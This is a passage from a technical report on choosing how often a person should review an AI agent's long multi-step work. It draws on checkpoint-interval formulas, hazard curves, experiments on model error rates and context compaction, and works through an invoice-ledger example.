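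The result is less stable in the newer release. With all pairs of runs included, nine of its ten strongest models have intervals below one. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten had an interval below one, and with only the tasks whose human times were estimates, none of six did. This may be partly because smaller samples widen the intervals. But the typical shift also moved closer to one in both subsets, so some of the apparent rise may come from combining tasks timed in two different ways.

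Even the older result may not show how risk changes during a run. GPT-5's estimated shift of 0.30 corresponds to a shape of about 3.3, which would mean that the hazard grows almost fivefold whenever elapsed time doubles. That seems too steep for an agent that merely accumulates mistakes. A simpler explanation is that agents can do some tasks and not others. Zhao cites a finding that for 83% of agent-task combinations in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. An agent that lacks a necessary skill fails every time, however well it keeps track of a long task. Zhao accepts that a low shift could also arise if difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs, and says that only observing the same task at several lengths would settle the question.

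### Experiments on a single growing task

Sinha and colleagues built a task that can run to any length without its steps getting harder. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so its failures come from errors in carrying out the steps. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

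All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of a correct total after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined. To test whether this was because the history was longer or because it contained mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones at a chosen error rate and measured accuracy at turn 100.

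Even when their history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. This is direct evidence of a rising hazard, because the hazard applies to runs with no errors so far. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, stayed nearly perfect under the same condition, so their hazard was close to flat over 100 turns. But every model that answered without reasoning got worse as the share of errors in its history increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

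Self-conditioning begins only after a first error, so it makes the damage worse but does not raise the hazard as defined here. It could still lower S(k) indirectly if a harmless or repaired mistake stays in the history and makes a serious one more likely.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents use reasoning models, so results from models that answer directly may exaggerate how quickly agents deteriorate. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, and doing additions in a single response differs from taking a long series of actions with tools.

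Deleting old turns also helped, because the shorter history contained fewer of the model's own mistakes. A running total depends only on the previous total and the next number, so the deletion removed nothing useful. An agent that still needs its earlier reasoning may do worse after the same deletion. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Mittal, whose models did worse with a shortened history.

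### A ledger scored at every step

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, comes closest to the accountant's problem. The model processes a ledger of 400 records, one per step. For each record, it must write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag the code if it appeared earlier. Serval scored each part separately to measure its hazard. The main tests used Qwen3 8B without reasoning, on 20 ledgers.

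The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Its hazard for copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step. For recognising duplicates, the hazard was 0.19% per step up to step 200 and 1.1% afterwards, and a repeat on a second machine gave nearly the same figures. Serval could not have seen any of these differences by recording only whether each finished ledger was correct.

The work became harder as the ledger grew, because the model had more old codes to compare with each new one. It missed duplicates from 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often late in the ledger than early on. But it missed 28 of 160 duplicates from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can occur only late. It also wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes as duplicates before step 200 and 39 of 3,740 after it.

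Some of these late errors followed other kinds of error, which could have influenced them, so Serval also counted only the steps with no earlier error of any kind in the same run. The rate of duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. This is the cleanest measurement of a rising hazard among these experiments, although it involves only eight errors. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 made too few errors to tell whether the hazard rose.

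Of the 32-billion-parameter model's 20 runs of the same job, 5 failed within 25 steps and 6 did not fail in 400. A pooled curve would show a high hazard at first and a lower one later. The number of runs is small, and the difference from the 8-billion-parameter model was not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

Serval also changed the count in the model's history by ten at one point, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later record, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. In another test, irrelevant text before each record disrupted the count, and the model received a single reminder after its first error. The count recovered for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but later went wrong again in 4 of those 8. If an accountant corrects a balance in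 a single message, the agent may not keep using the corrected figure.

### When an error enters and when it shows

The shape of a hazard also depends on which event counts as the failure. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond recovery. In one of their examples, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of final failure. Without any recovery, the hazard of a first error stays at 3%, but the hazard of final failure rises from zero at step 1 to about 1.1% at step 11 and 2.1% at step 31, because contaminated runs take time to fail. A team that records only final failures would see a rising hazard even though the risk of making an error is constant.

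The delay between a fault and its visible effects can be long. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. In 37 of 88 runs that people had also labelled, Claude placed the origin before the step that the people considered decisive, though such judgements are partly subjective. The early faults do not show that the hazard is highest at the start, because the hazard is the share of all still-correct runs that go wrong at a given point, and the sample contains no successful runs.

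Success rates measured after an error also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding system, using GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the agent, but the file may also have been hard to edit, in which case the comparison again separates hard tasks from easy ones.

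### What a team needs to record

A team can estimate S(k) directly if it labels individual steps. For each run, a reviewer finds the first error that spoils the result and records the step where it entered, not the step where somebody noticed it. The estimate has to include successful runs as well as failed ones. If 90 of 100 test ledgers are correct after 10 invoices and 81 are correct after 20, then S(10) is 0.90, S(20) is 0.81, and the average hazard is about 1% per step in both halves.

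Checking every step takes a lot of work. A tester can instead stop the agent after different amounts of the same task and check only the final state. For example, the tester could give the agent a full ledger and stop it after 5, 10, 20 or 40 invoices. The share of correct states at each length estimates S(5), S(10) and so on. Mittal's hidden-chain task allows a rough version of this calculation because its chains differ only in length. If a shorter chain behaves like the start of a longer one, Qwen2.5-72B's success rates at 4, 8 and 16 steps imply an average hazard of about 3% per step from steps 5 to 8 and about 21% per step from steps 9 to 16.

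Either kind of data can still mix easy and hard ledgers. The team should therefore record what kind of ledger each run used, and run each ledger more than once. If the hazard falls in the pooled results but not among runs of the same ledger, the fall comes from the mixture.

Some tests also have to start in the middle of a task, because S(k) counts from the last verified state, which may be invoice 200 of a long ledger. In Serval's ledger, the 8-billion-parameter model made duplicate errors several times as often after step 200 as before it. A review at step 200 could confirm that every earlier entry was correct, but the agent could still confuse the old codes with new ones. An interval set from tests that always start with an empty ledger would then be too long.

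## What is the best interval when every step is equally likely to fail?

A failure curve with a constant hazard is the easiest to plan around. If ε is the risk of an error at each step, then S(k), the chance of completing k steps without an error, is (1 − ε)^k, and a short formula gives the best interval. The formula is related to a rule that engineers have used since the 1970s to decide how often a long-running program should save its state.

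### The rule for saving a program's state

A program that crashes has to restart from its last saved state. Frequent saves waste time, and rare ones mean losing more work in each crash. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the total loss is smallest when the time between saves is about

√(2 × time to save × mean time between failures).

Young's example was an IBM installation where jobs failed every 14.72 hours on average and a save took 15 seconds. The rule gives an interval of 21 minutes.

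Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives the same rule. If a save takes w minutes and happens every t minutes, saving takes up a share w/t of the time. If failures come every M minutes on average, each one loses about t/2 minutes of work, because a crash is equally likely at any point between two saves. Failures therefore waste a further share t/(2M) of the time. The sum of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, at t = √(2wM). Because of the square root, a computer that fails a quarter as often needs to save only half as often.

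Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs and had a failure about every three hours. Epoch AI estimates that each save took 2.5 seconds and that the best interval between saves was about 4 minutes. At that interval, it estimates, saving and recovery would use about 2.1% of the training time.

The rule assumes that the time between failures is long compared with the time a save takes. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, tested this in simulations with five-minute saves and ten-minute restarts. A simple model like Young's predicted the total running time well when failures came every 24 hours, but failed completely when they came every 15 minutes. Young's interval was still useful, however, because Daly calculated that it adds less than 5% to the running time even when a save takes half as long as the mean time between failures. Daly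 also found that the restart time does not affect the best interval.

### Why the factor of 2 disappears

An agent that matches invoice 8 to the wrong payment carries on working, and the accountant finds the mistake only at the next review. The agent then has to redo all k steps since the last review. Reviews add c/k per step and redone work adds about εk, so the total is lowest when the two are equal, at k = √(c/ε). Young's answer was √(2c/ε) because he assumed that people notice a failure as soon as it happens, which means losing only about half the interval on average.

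Young's formula keeps its factor of 2 when errors are discovered late, as long as the delay does not depend on the interval. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studied computing errors that are detected only after a delay, and found that the formula still held as a first approximation. The delay added the same loss to every error, however often the program saved. In the accountant's case, the review is the only way to find errors, so a longer interval also means a longer delay.

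Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the exact cost for an agent that redoes a whole interval whenever a review finds an error. One attempt at an interval costs k steps plus a review, or k + c. It passes with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the agent needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. A task of n steps has n/k intervals, which gives a total cost of

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k).

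To find the minimum, write β for −log(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. The logarithm of the cost per useful step is log(1 + c/k) + βk. Its slope is zero when k² + ck = c/β, and solving that for k gives

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c).

If k* is not a whole number, the best interval is one of the two whole numbers next to it. When c × ε is small, k* is close to √(c/ε).

### A worked example

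Our accountant now has a better agent, with a 2% chance of error on each invoice. Each review costs as much as four of the agent's steps. With ε = 0.02 and c = 4, the formula gives k* = 12.2, so she should review after every 12 invoices. The table shows the cost per finished invoice, where 1 would mean no reviews and no redone work.

| Interval k | Chance that an interval is correct | Average attempts per interval | Cost per finished invoice |
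|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.02 | 5.10 |
| 6 | 89% | 1.13 | 1.88 |
| 12 | 78% | 1.27 | 1.70 |
| 24 | 62% | 1.62 | 1.89 |
| 50 | 36% | 2.75 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 13% | 7.54 | 7.84 |

At the best interval, more than a fifth of reviews find an error. Reviewing often enough to lower that share would add more in review costs than it saved in redone work. For the agent in the earlier example, which has a 5% risk of error at each step, the best interval is 7 invoices, and each finished invoice would cost about 2.25.

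Young's rule, which includes a factor of 2, would give an interval of 20 here. Using it by mistake would raise the overhead by about 6%.

The square-root shortcut gives too long an interval when reviews are expensive. With c = 100 and the same 2% risk, √(c/ε) gives 71 steps, while the exact formula gives 36. The longer interval costs 29% more. However expensive a review is, the best interval k* never exceeds 1/β. Here that limit is about 50 steps, close to the average number of steps to the first error. Daly found a similar limit for computers. Once a save takes more than twice the mean time between failures, the best interval between saves is that mean time.

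A fixed penalty for each rejected interval hardly changes the best interval, much like the restart time in Daly's model. If explaining an error to the agent adds the equivalent of ten steps, the total rises but the best interval is still 12, because the number of errors depends mainly on how many steps the agent takes and much less on how they are grouped.

### How much precision the choice needs

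Halving the interval from 12 to 6, or doubling it to 24, raises total effort by only about 11%, because review and redone work move in opposite directions. Going from 12 to 24 cuts review from 0.42 to 0.27 agent steps per finished invoice but raises redone work from 0.27 to 0.62.

For a ledger of 100 invoices, any interval from 10 to 15 takes between 170 and 174 steps in total, including any shorter last group. The accountant can therefore let the agent finish a supplier's invoices before it stops. Young gave similar advice about programs that could save only at the end of steps of varying length, calling the calculated interval a design goal.

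The same flatness makes errors in estimating ε less serious than they might seem. If the true risk is 2% but the accountant believes it is 0.5%, she will choose an interval of 26 and spend about 15% more than necessary. If she believes it is 8%, she will choose 5 and spend about 17% more.

Large errors in choosing the interval do more harm when it is too long than when it is too short. Reviewing after every step costs three times the minimum, which is the most that too short an interval can cost, because no interval is shorter than one step. The cost of too long an interval has no such limit, since the number of attempts grows exponentially with k. A single review at the end of 100 invoices costs 4.6 times the minimum, and a single review at the end of 200 would be far worse. An accountant who has little idea of the risk should therefore start with a short interval.

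### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI. Each task was a chain of 16 steps, and at each step the model had to multiply a number by one constant, add another and keep the last 16 digits. On calibration data it made an error in 4.9% of steps. If that risk is constant, the model should complete 44.8% of chains correctly, and it did so for 51 of 100.

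A program then checked the model's work after every k steps. If a check failed, the model went back to the start of the interval. The results were close to the forecasts, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

| Interval k | Forecast attempts per interval | Measured attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

The researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the intervals they compared, the ones that needed the fewest calls were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula predicted. Because the researchers chose these values for a check rather than measuring them, the experiment mainly tests whether intervals pass as often as a constant risk of failure per step predicts. The match at 16 calls per check is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula's optimum there is between 11 and 12 steps, and its predictions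 for 8 and 16 steps are within half a percent of each other.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues compared checking and rollback with other policies, including no checking, a vote among repeated answers, and a check by the model itself after each step. Using calibration data, they looked for policies likely to fail on no more than 10% of chains and chose the one expected to use the fewest model-call equivalents. That policy was to check every 4 steps and roll back after an error. On 100 new chains, it failed once and used 25.2 model-call equivalents per chain, exactly as forecast. Of the policies that met the target, it used the fewest.

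These forecasts came true, but the task suits the formula unusually well. Every step is the same kind of calculation, and a program did all the checking. It could combine the constants for a whole interval and compute the right answer directly, so checking 16 steps was as simple as checking one. An accountant reviewing a group of invoices has no such shortcut and can overlook a mistake.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

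The formula depends on several conditions that real work may not meet. The table shows which way the best interval moves when any one of them is not met.

| Assumption | What may happen instead | Best k |
|---|---|---|
| A review finds every error | A missed error spoils later intervals until another review catches it | Shorter |
| A review costs the same at any length | Longer intervals take longer to review | Shorter |
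| The risk is the same at every step | The risk rises or falls within an interval | Shorter if it rises, longer if it falls, for the same S(12) |
| A second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first | The agent fails again at the same place | Shorter |
| The agent redoes the whole interval | The agent redoes only the work after the first error | Longer |
| Rollback is possible | An action cannot be undone | No fixed k is enough; the review has to come before the action |

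The second row can change the answer. Zhao and colleagues show that if review time is proportional to the number of steps, the best interval is a single step, because waiting saves no review time.

Repeated failure is easy to overlook because it doesn't show in the average risk. Suppose one invoice in 25 is hard, with a 50% chance of error on every attempt, and the agent never fails on the others. The average risk is still 2%, but whenever an interval contains a hard invoice, the agent may have to redo the easy ones around it several times. If the accountant can't tell in advance which invoices are hard, the best interval falls from 12 to about 8. GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one intermediate number to another, although the attempts measured in the first test show no sign of a penalty.

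If the accountant can tell which invoices are hard, she should review after those and leave longer gaps elsewhere. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) tested three fixed schedules, with a check by a large model every 3, 5 or 7 steps. Even the best of them cost more per task than checks triggered by events in the agent's work.

A fixed interval still works well when the risk varies modestly. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the hazard always stays between two values, regardless of what happened earlier in the run, the expected cost stays between the costs that the formula gives for those values. With c = 4 and a hazard between 1% and 3%, an interval of 12 has an expected cost between 1.50 and 1.92 per finished invoice. If the hazard were constant at either end of that range, this expected cost would be within 3% of the lowest achievable with any interval.

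Full rollback is often unnecessary. In the procedure that Zhou and colleagues modelled, the person finds and corrects the first wrong step in a faulty interval, and the agent redoes only what follows. If errors are rare, the agent redoes about half the interval, so the factor of 2 returns to the formula. For our accountant, the best interval would rise from about 12 to about 20 if finding the error takes little time. If later invoices don't depend on the faulty one, even less work is lost. Some computer systems also redo only the tasks that a failure affected. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) describes one such system and leaves open whether the Young and Daly rule is accurate for it.

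### Cheap checks between reviews

Automatic checks can lengthen the interval k by far more than fine-tuning k can reduce the work per useful step. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a 5% risk of error per step and a perfect review that takes as much work as two steps. Without other checks, the best interval is about 5 steps, which requires 1.81 steps of work, including review, per useful step.

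With an automatic check after every step, the best interval rises to 51 steps and the cost falls to 1.41, including the cost of the checks. Each check costs a fifth as much as a step, catches 99% of wrong steps and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones. The agent repeats any rejected step, and the risk that an accepted step is wrong drops to about 0.06%.

For the invoice agent, such a check might confirm that each payment matches the invoice amount and that no payment appears twice. The gain in the example depends on the 99% figure and on failures being independent. A rule that compares amounts would not detect a payment matched to the wrong supplier for the same amount, so those errors would reach the accountant as often as before.

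### Can short intervals make the agent worse?

The formula uses the same risk of agent error for every interval. Stopping after every step could change that risk, for example if the agent loses track of the rest of the task.

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, provide some evidence, though they studied how an agent receives its instructions, not how people review its work. They used 13 sets of business tasks, such as classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud, each with a written procedure. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server released one step at a time, waiting for the model to report that it had finished each step before releasing the next.

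Across 12 of the task sets, the three more capable models gave a smaller share of correct answers when they received one step at a time. That share fell by 2.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 3.8 for Kimi K2.5 and 4.7 for GLM 5. The small model Ministral 3 8B gained 2.3 points, which could be chance. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

Part of the decline is less worrying because it came from the loss of shortcuts. When models could see the whole procedure, they sometimes reached the right answer without using the tools it required. In one set of tasks on verifying businesses' identities, these shortcuts accounted for 31–49% of correct answers. Giving models one step at a time removed nearly all of these shortcuts. When Schabert and Peters counted only correct answers from runs that had used at least half the expected tools, Ministral gained 6.5 points, and GLM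 5 was the only model with a statistically clear loss, of 2.9 points.

The largest losses came in procedures with many branches, where the right choice at one step may depend on what comes later. By the same stricter count, average accuracy across the four models fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14 on one of the referral-fraud tasks. Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the models' inability to look ahead. They also gave the models some extra instructions in the step-by-step condition, so hiding the later steps may not explain the whole difference.

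An agent can hand control back without losing access to information. The accountant can stop it after each invoice and still leave it the full ledger and procedure. If she instead splits the job into a hundred separate one-invoice requests, the agent is more likely to miss connections between invoices, such as a single payment that covers two of them.

Working in small steps can also help. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 maths problems, in which each problem depended on the answer to an earlier one. The model got the final answer right in 65 chains when it solved the whole chain in one response. It got all 70 right when it received one problem at a time, with only the earlier results it needed, and a model checked each answer. The difference is small and the checks may account for it, but the short steps did no visible harm on this task.

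## How should the interval differ between a cliff and a gradual decline?

If the agent's risk of error is constant, an interval twice the best length costs the accountant only about 11% more. She has much less room to misjudge the interval if the agent works well for a while and then fails abruptly. Comparing the two cases requires a cost formula that works for any failure curve.

### A rule for any failure curve

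Zhao and colleagues derive their cost formula for a constant hazard. The extension below is new to this report, and no experiment has tested it.

In the constant-risk formula, an interval passes with probability (1 − ε)^k. Replacing that with S(k) makes the cost per useful step

(k + c) / (k × S(k)).

As before, this assumes that a review finds every error and that the agent redoes the whole interval if there is one. It also assumes that every attempt follows the same reliability curve, measured from the last verified state.

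Suppose the accountant adds one step to an interval of k steps. Each review now covers more invoices, but the interval passes less often. The extra step lowers the cost only if its hazard is below

c / ((k + 1)(k + c)).

On a smooth curve, the best interval is the k at which the hazard equals c/(k(k + c)). The agent should keep working until the risk of the next step outweighs the benefit of less frequent review.

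With c = 4, the limit is 7.4% for the 6th step, 2.6% for the 11th, 1.2% for the 17th and 0.5% for the 26th. The limit falls because a longer interval puts more finished work at risk, and extending it further saves less reviewing. A constant hazard of 2% is below the limit for the 12th step (2.2%) and above it for the 13th (1.9%), so the best interval is 12 steps, which matches the constant-risk formula.

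The rule can stop too early if one step has a high risk and the steps after it are easy. It is safer to calculate the cost at every k and choose the k with the lowest cost.

### Falling, constant and rising risk

The next table compares four agents that each have a 78% chance of completing 12 invoices without an error. They differ only in how the risk of an error changes as the agent works, which always follows a Weibull curve. Each review again counts as four steps.

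| Hazard each time the number of steps doubles | Best interval | Cost at best interval | Cost at 6 | Cost at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a quarter | 18 | 1.66 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| Stays the same | 12 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Doubles | 9 | 1.66 | 1.77 | 3.08 |
| Grows 16-fold | 9 | 1.53 | 1.68 | about 2,730 |

The best intervals differ by only a factor of two. An accountant who didn't know the shape of the decline could review the work after every 6 invoices and stay within 18% of the minimum. If she reviewed it after every 24, she would stay very close to the minimum with the first agent, but the last agent would almost never finish an interval.

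A falling hazard doesn't always justify a long interval, because the fall may come from a mixture of easy and hard work. Take the earlier example in which half the ledgers carry a 1% risk at every step and half carry 20%. Putting the pooled curve into the formula gives an interval of 8, which is too long. When an interval on a hard ledger fails, the next attempt is on the same hard ledger, so the pooled curve understates the number of attempts. If the accountant can't tell the ledgers apart, the best interval is 3, and an interval of 8 costs 52% more. If she can, she should use 18 on the easy ledgers and 3 on the hard ones.

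### An agent that fails after step 16

Now suppose the agent has a 0.5% risk of error at each of the first 16 steps after a review, and a 50% risk at every step after that. The accountant has tested it only on short runs, so she sees a steady 0.5% risk, applies the constant-risk formula with c = 4, and sets the interval at 26.

| Interval | Chance of passing | Cost per finished invoice | Cost if the risk had stayed at 0.5% |
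|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 12 | 94% | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 92% | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 17 | 46% | 2.68 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 6% | 20.8 | 1.33 |
| 26 | 0.09% | about 1,280 | 1.31 |

At 26 steps, the agent would need about 1,100 attempts to get one interval right. If the decline had been gradual, an interval of 26 would have saved only about 3% compared with 16. The accountant therefore risks a large loss for a small gain whenever she extends an interval beyond the lengths she has tested.

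In practice, she would notice after a few failures and shorten the interval. A milder cliff could go unnoticed for longer. If the risk at each step after step 16 were 10% instead of 50%, about a third of the 26-step intervals would still pass, and she might blame the failures on bad luck while spending 2.6 times the minimum.

The best interval is 16 in both cases. The risk limit for the 17th step is 1.2%, so any lasting jump above that is a reason to stop at 16. The interval depends almost entirely on where the cliff is, while the cliff's height determines how much harm a mistake does.

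The opposite mistake raises the cost much less. Suppose the accountant tests only 20-step runs, finds that 6% succeed, and assumes a constant risk. She would estimate a risk of about 13% per step and choose an interval of 4, which brings the cost to 2.04 per finished invoice, about 50% above the minimum.

### When the position of the cliff is uncertain

She will rarely know the last safe step exactly. Suppose it is equally likely to be any step from 12 to 20, with an average of 16. How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the cliff moves between attempts or stays at one step that she doesn't know.

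| Interval | Average cost if the cliff moves at each attempt | Average cost if it stays in one unknown place |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 12 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 13 | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| 14 | 1.60 | 1.98 |
| 16 | 2.05 | 5.19 |

The best interval is 12, the earliest position she considers possible. It is about 5% worse than the best she could do if she knew the cliff was at 16. Setting the interval at the average position is at least 50% worse, because the agent goes over the cliff before the review in four cases out of nine. The results in the right-hand column are worse because a second attempt fails at the same place as the first, although she could limit that loss by shortening the interval after a few failures.

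An interval of 12 steps is still best under a bell-shaped distribution in which the cliff is five times as likely to come after step 16 as after step 12 or step 20, with the probability falling evenly on either side of 16. Going from 12 to 13 steps saves about 2% on reviews, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the cliff comes right after step 12 is below about 3%, or half that if the cliff stays in one place. If reviews were more expensive, she could accept a higher chance.

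Applied to Mittal's results for the hidden-chain task, the formula with c = 4 gives Qwen2.5-72B a cost per useful step of 2.0 at an interval of 4 steps, 1.7 at 8 and 9.6 at 16. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in all runs at 4 steps, 67% at 8 and 27% at 16, which gives 2.0, 2.2 and 4.6. DeepSeek-V3 was more reliable at 16 steps, but its best tested interval is 4 steps, compared with 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. Each success rate probably comes from only 15 runs, so the difference between the models at 8 steps could be chance. The increase at 16 steps is much clearer. Mittal tested no length between 8 and 16, so an interval of 12 would be risky for either model.

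### Does a handback reset the risk?

The calculations so far count the steps to the cliff from the last review, which is right if each review gives the agent a fresh start. But when an accountant checks ten entries and types "continue", the agent still has the same long history in its context. If that history causes the failures, the cliff comes at the same total number of steps however often she reviews the work.

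Suppose the agent's risk jumps to 50% after step 16 of the whole session and reviews don't reset it. From step 17 on, the accountant's best option is to review every invoice, which takes the equivalent of 10 steps per finished invoice. A ledger of 100 invoices would take the equivalent of about 860 steps. If every review did reset the risk, she could review every 16 steps throughout, and the same ledger would take the equivalent of about 140.

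A reset is worth a lot of effort in this case. Even if briefing a fresh session took the equivalent of ten steps each time, the ledger would still take only about 200 steps. With a constant hazard, the same briefing would add steps without improving reliability, because a fresh agent is no more reliable than one that has been running for a long time.

A fresh session helps when the risk comes from old mistakes or irrelevant text, because both disappear with the old context. In Serval's ledger test, though, the work itself grew because the agent had to compare each new code with all the earlier ones, and it would still have to do so in a new session. Sorting the codes with a program would help more, as would splitting the ledger into parts that don't share codes.

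The accountant can test this by making two copies of verified ledgers at the point where the agent usually starts to fail. She lets the agent continue in the old session on one copy and starts a new session on the other. If the new session runs much longer before failing, the accumulated context was at least part of the cause. If both fail equally soon, the cause is probably the task.

### Experiments on shortened context

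The nearest thing to a reset in current agents is compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the software replaces the old history with a summary before the window fills. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model.

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes accumulated context as harmful because performance falls sharply as the context grows. It also criticises the two usual ways of deciding when to compact it. Waiting until the window is nearly full leaves stale and mistaken text in place for many steps, and compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a piece of work and erase information the agent still needs.

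Published results on the benefit of compaction conflict:

- *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a paper on a compaction product, reports a gain of 12 percentage points on long sessions of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The agent was working in a window that was tight for the amount of reasoning it did. The paper states that the gain also requires compaction to start early enough and the agent to work long enough.
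- *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found no meaningful difference for two models with windows of a million tokens. Their performance stayed about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens, at 380,000 or in between. No method consistently beat the default, in which the agent writes its own summary, even when the software saved the full history to a file.
- In Mittal's test, where a shortened history made the decline steeper, each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with the shortened one.

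These results could all be correct. A reset can help when the context window is small or crowded. The models with million-token windows may have been far from any cliff at 380,000 tokens, or the benchmark tasks may have needed little of the deleted history. Mittal's older models also lost some of their own reasoning with the history. There is only weak evidence that accumulated context alone causes a cliff for an agent built on a current model with a large window.

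Mittal also delivered all the operations in a single message instead of one per turn. The odds of success then fell by about 33% per doubling, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with the full history. Splitting the work into more turns apparently did not slow the decline, so there is little reason to expect a pause alone to help.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of maths problems. When the model received the whole history at each step, it got 67 of 70 chains right and used 35,124 input tokens per chain. When it received only the earlier results it needed, and a model checked each answer, it got all 70 right and used 3,217 input tokens per chain. The shorter input didn't visibly reduce accuracy, though the checks may have helped.

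Success rates for whole tasks don't show whether the hazard falls after a reset. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It takes a run in which the agent completed the task, compacts the context partway through, and measures how much this disrupts the rest. Because every original run succeeded, the design is better suited to detecting harm from a reset than benefit.

A handback is a good moment for a reset because the accountant has just verified the ledger. The new session can start from the verified file instead of a summary that may repeat the agent's mistakes. She should also pass on open questions and any instructions that still apply, and reset at a natural break, such as the end of a supplier's invoices.

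Splitting the task into separate jobs goes further, because each agent sees only its own part. This suits ledgers whose suppliers are independent of one another. Otherwise the agents can miss connections between the parts, as with the one-invoice requests described earlier.

### Shorter intervals as the risk rises

If a reset is impossible or doesn't work, the accountant can review more often as the session goes on. Engineers worked out the theory for machines whose failures stay hidden until inspection, such as safety valves and standby generators. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan showed how to schedule inspections to minimise the combined cost of checking and undetected failure. Their model assumes that an inspection leaves the machine's risk unchanged, so it applies to an agent that a review does not reset.

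Let F(x) be the probability that the machine has failed by time x, and f(x) the rate at which that probability is rising. If the last two inspections took place at times x₁ and x₂, the time until the next one is

(F(x₂) − F(x₁)) / f(x₂) − c.

Here c is the length of undetected failure that would be as bad as one inspection. When f is constant throughout the previous interval, the fraction equals that interval's length, so the next interval is shorter by c. When f rises, the next interval is shorter still. With a constant hazard, f falls just fast enough to keep the intervals equal.

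The formula calculates each interval from the previous ones, so the engineer has to guess the first. If a later interval comes out longer than the one before it, the guess was too long, and if one comes out negative, the guess was too short. Successive intervals always shrink if the failure times meet a technical condition slightly stricter than a rising hazard. Weibull curves with a rising hazard meet this condition.

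The chapter *Inspection Policies* in Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives an example in which the hazard grows in proportion to age. The first inspection comes after 206 time units, and the next four follow at intervals of 102, 85, 75 and 69. The first interval is long because a new machine rarely fails.

The original model measures loss by the time between a failure and its discovery. The accountant's loss includes all the work since the last good review, because the agent redoes it. Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, studied that case for production lines, where a factory may have to scrap or rework everything it has made since the last satisfactory inspection, and proved that the best intervals still shrink under the same condition.

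The exact schedule is laborious to calculate, but there is a simple approximation. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, assumed inspections are so frequent that only their rate matters. With Munford's adjustment for redone work, the interval at any point is about √(c/h), where h is the current hazard. This is the earlier square-root rule with the risk updated at each point. For c = 4, the interval is about 28 steps at a hazard of 0.5%, 14 at 2% and 7 at 8%. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection Policies: Comparisons and Modifications*, tested a closely related rule on one example and found that it cost less than 0.5% more than the best schedule.

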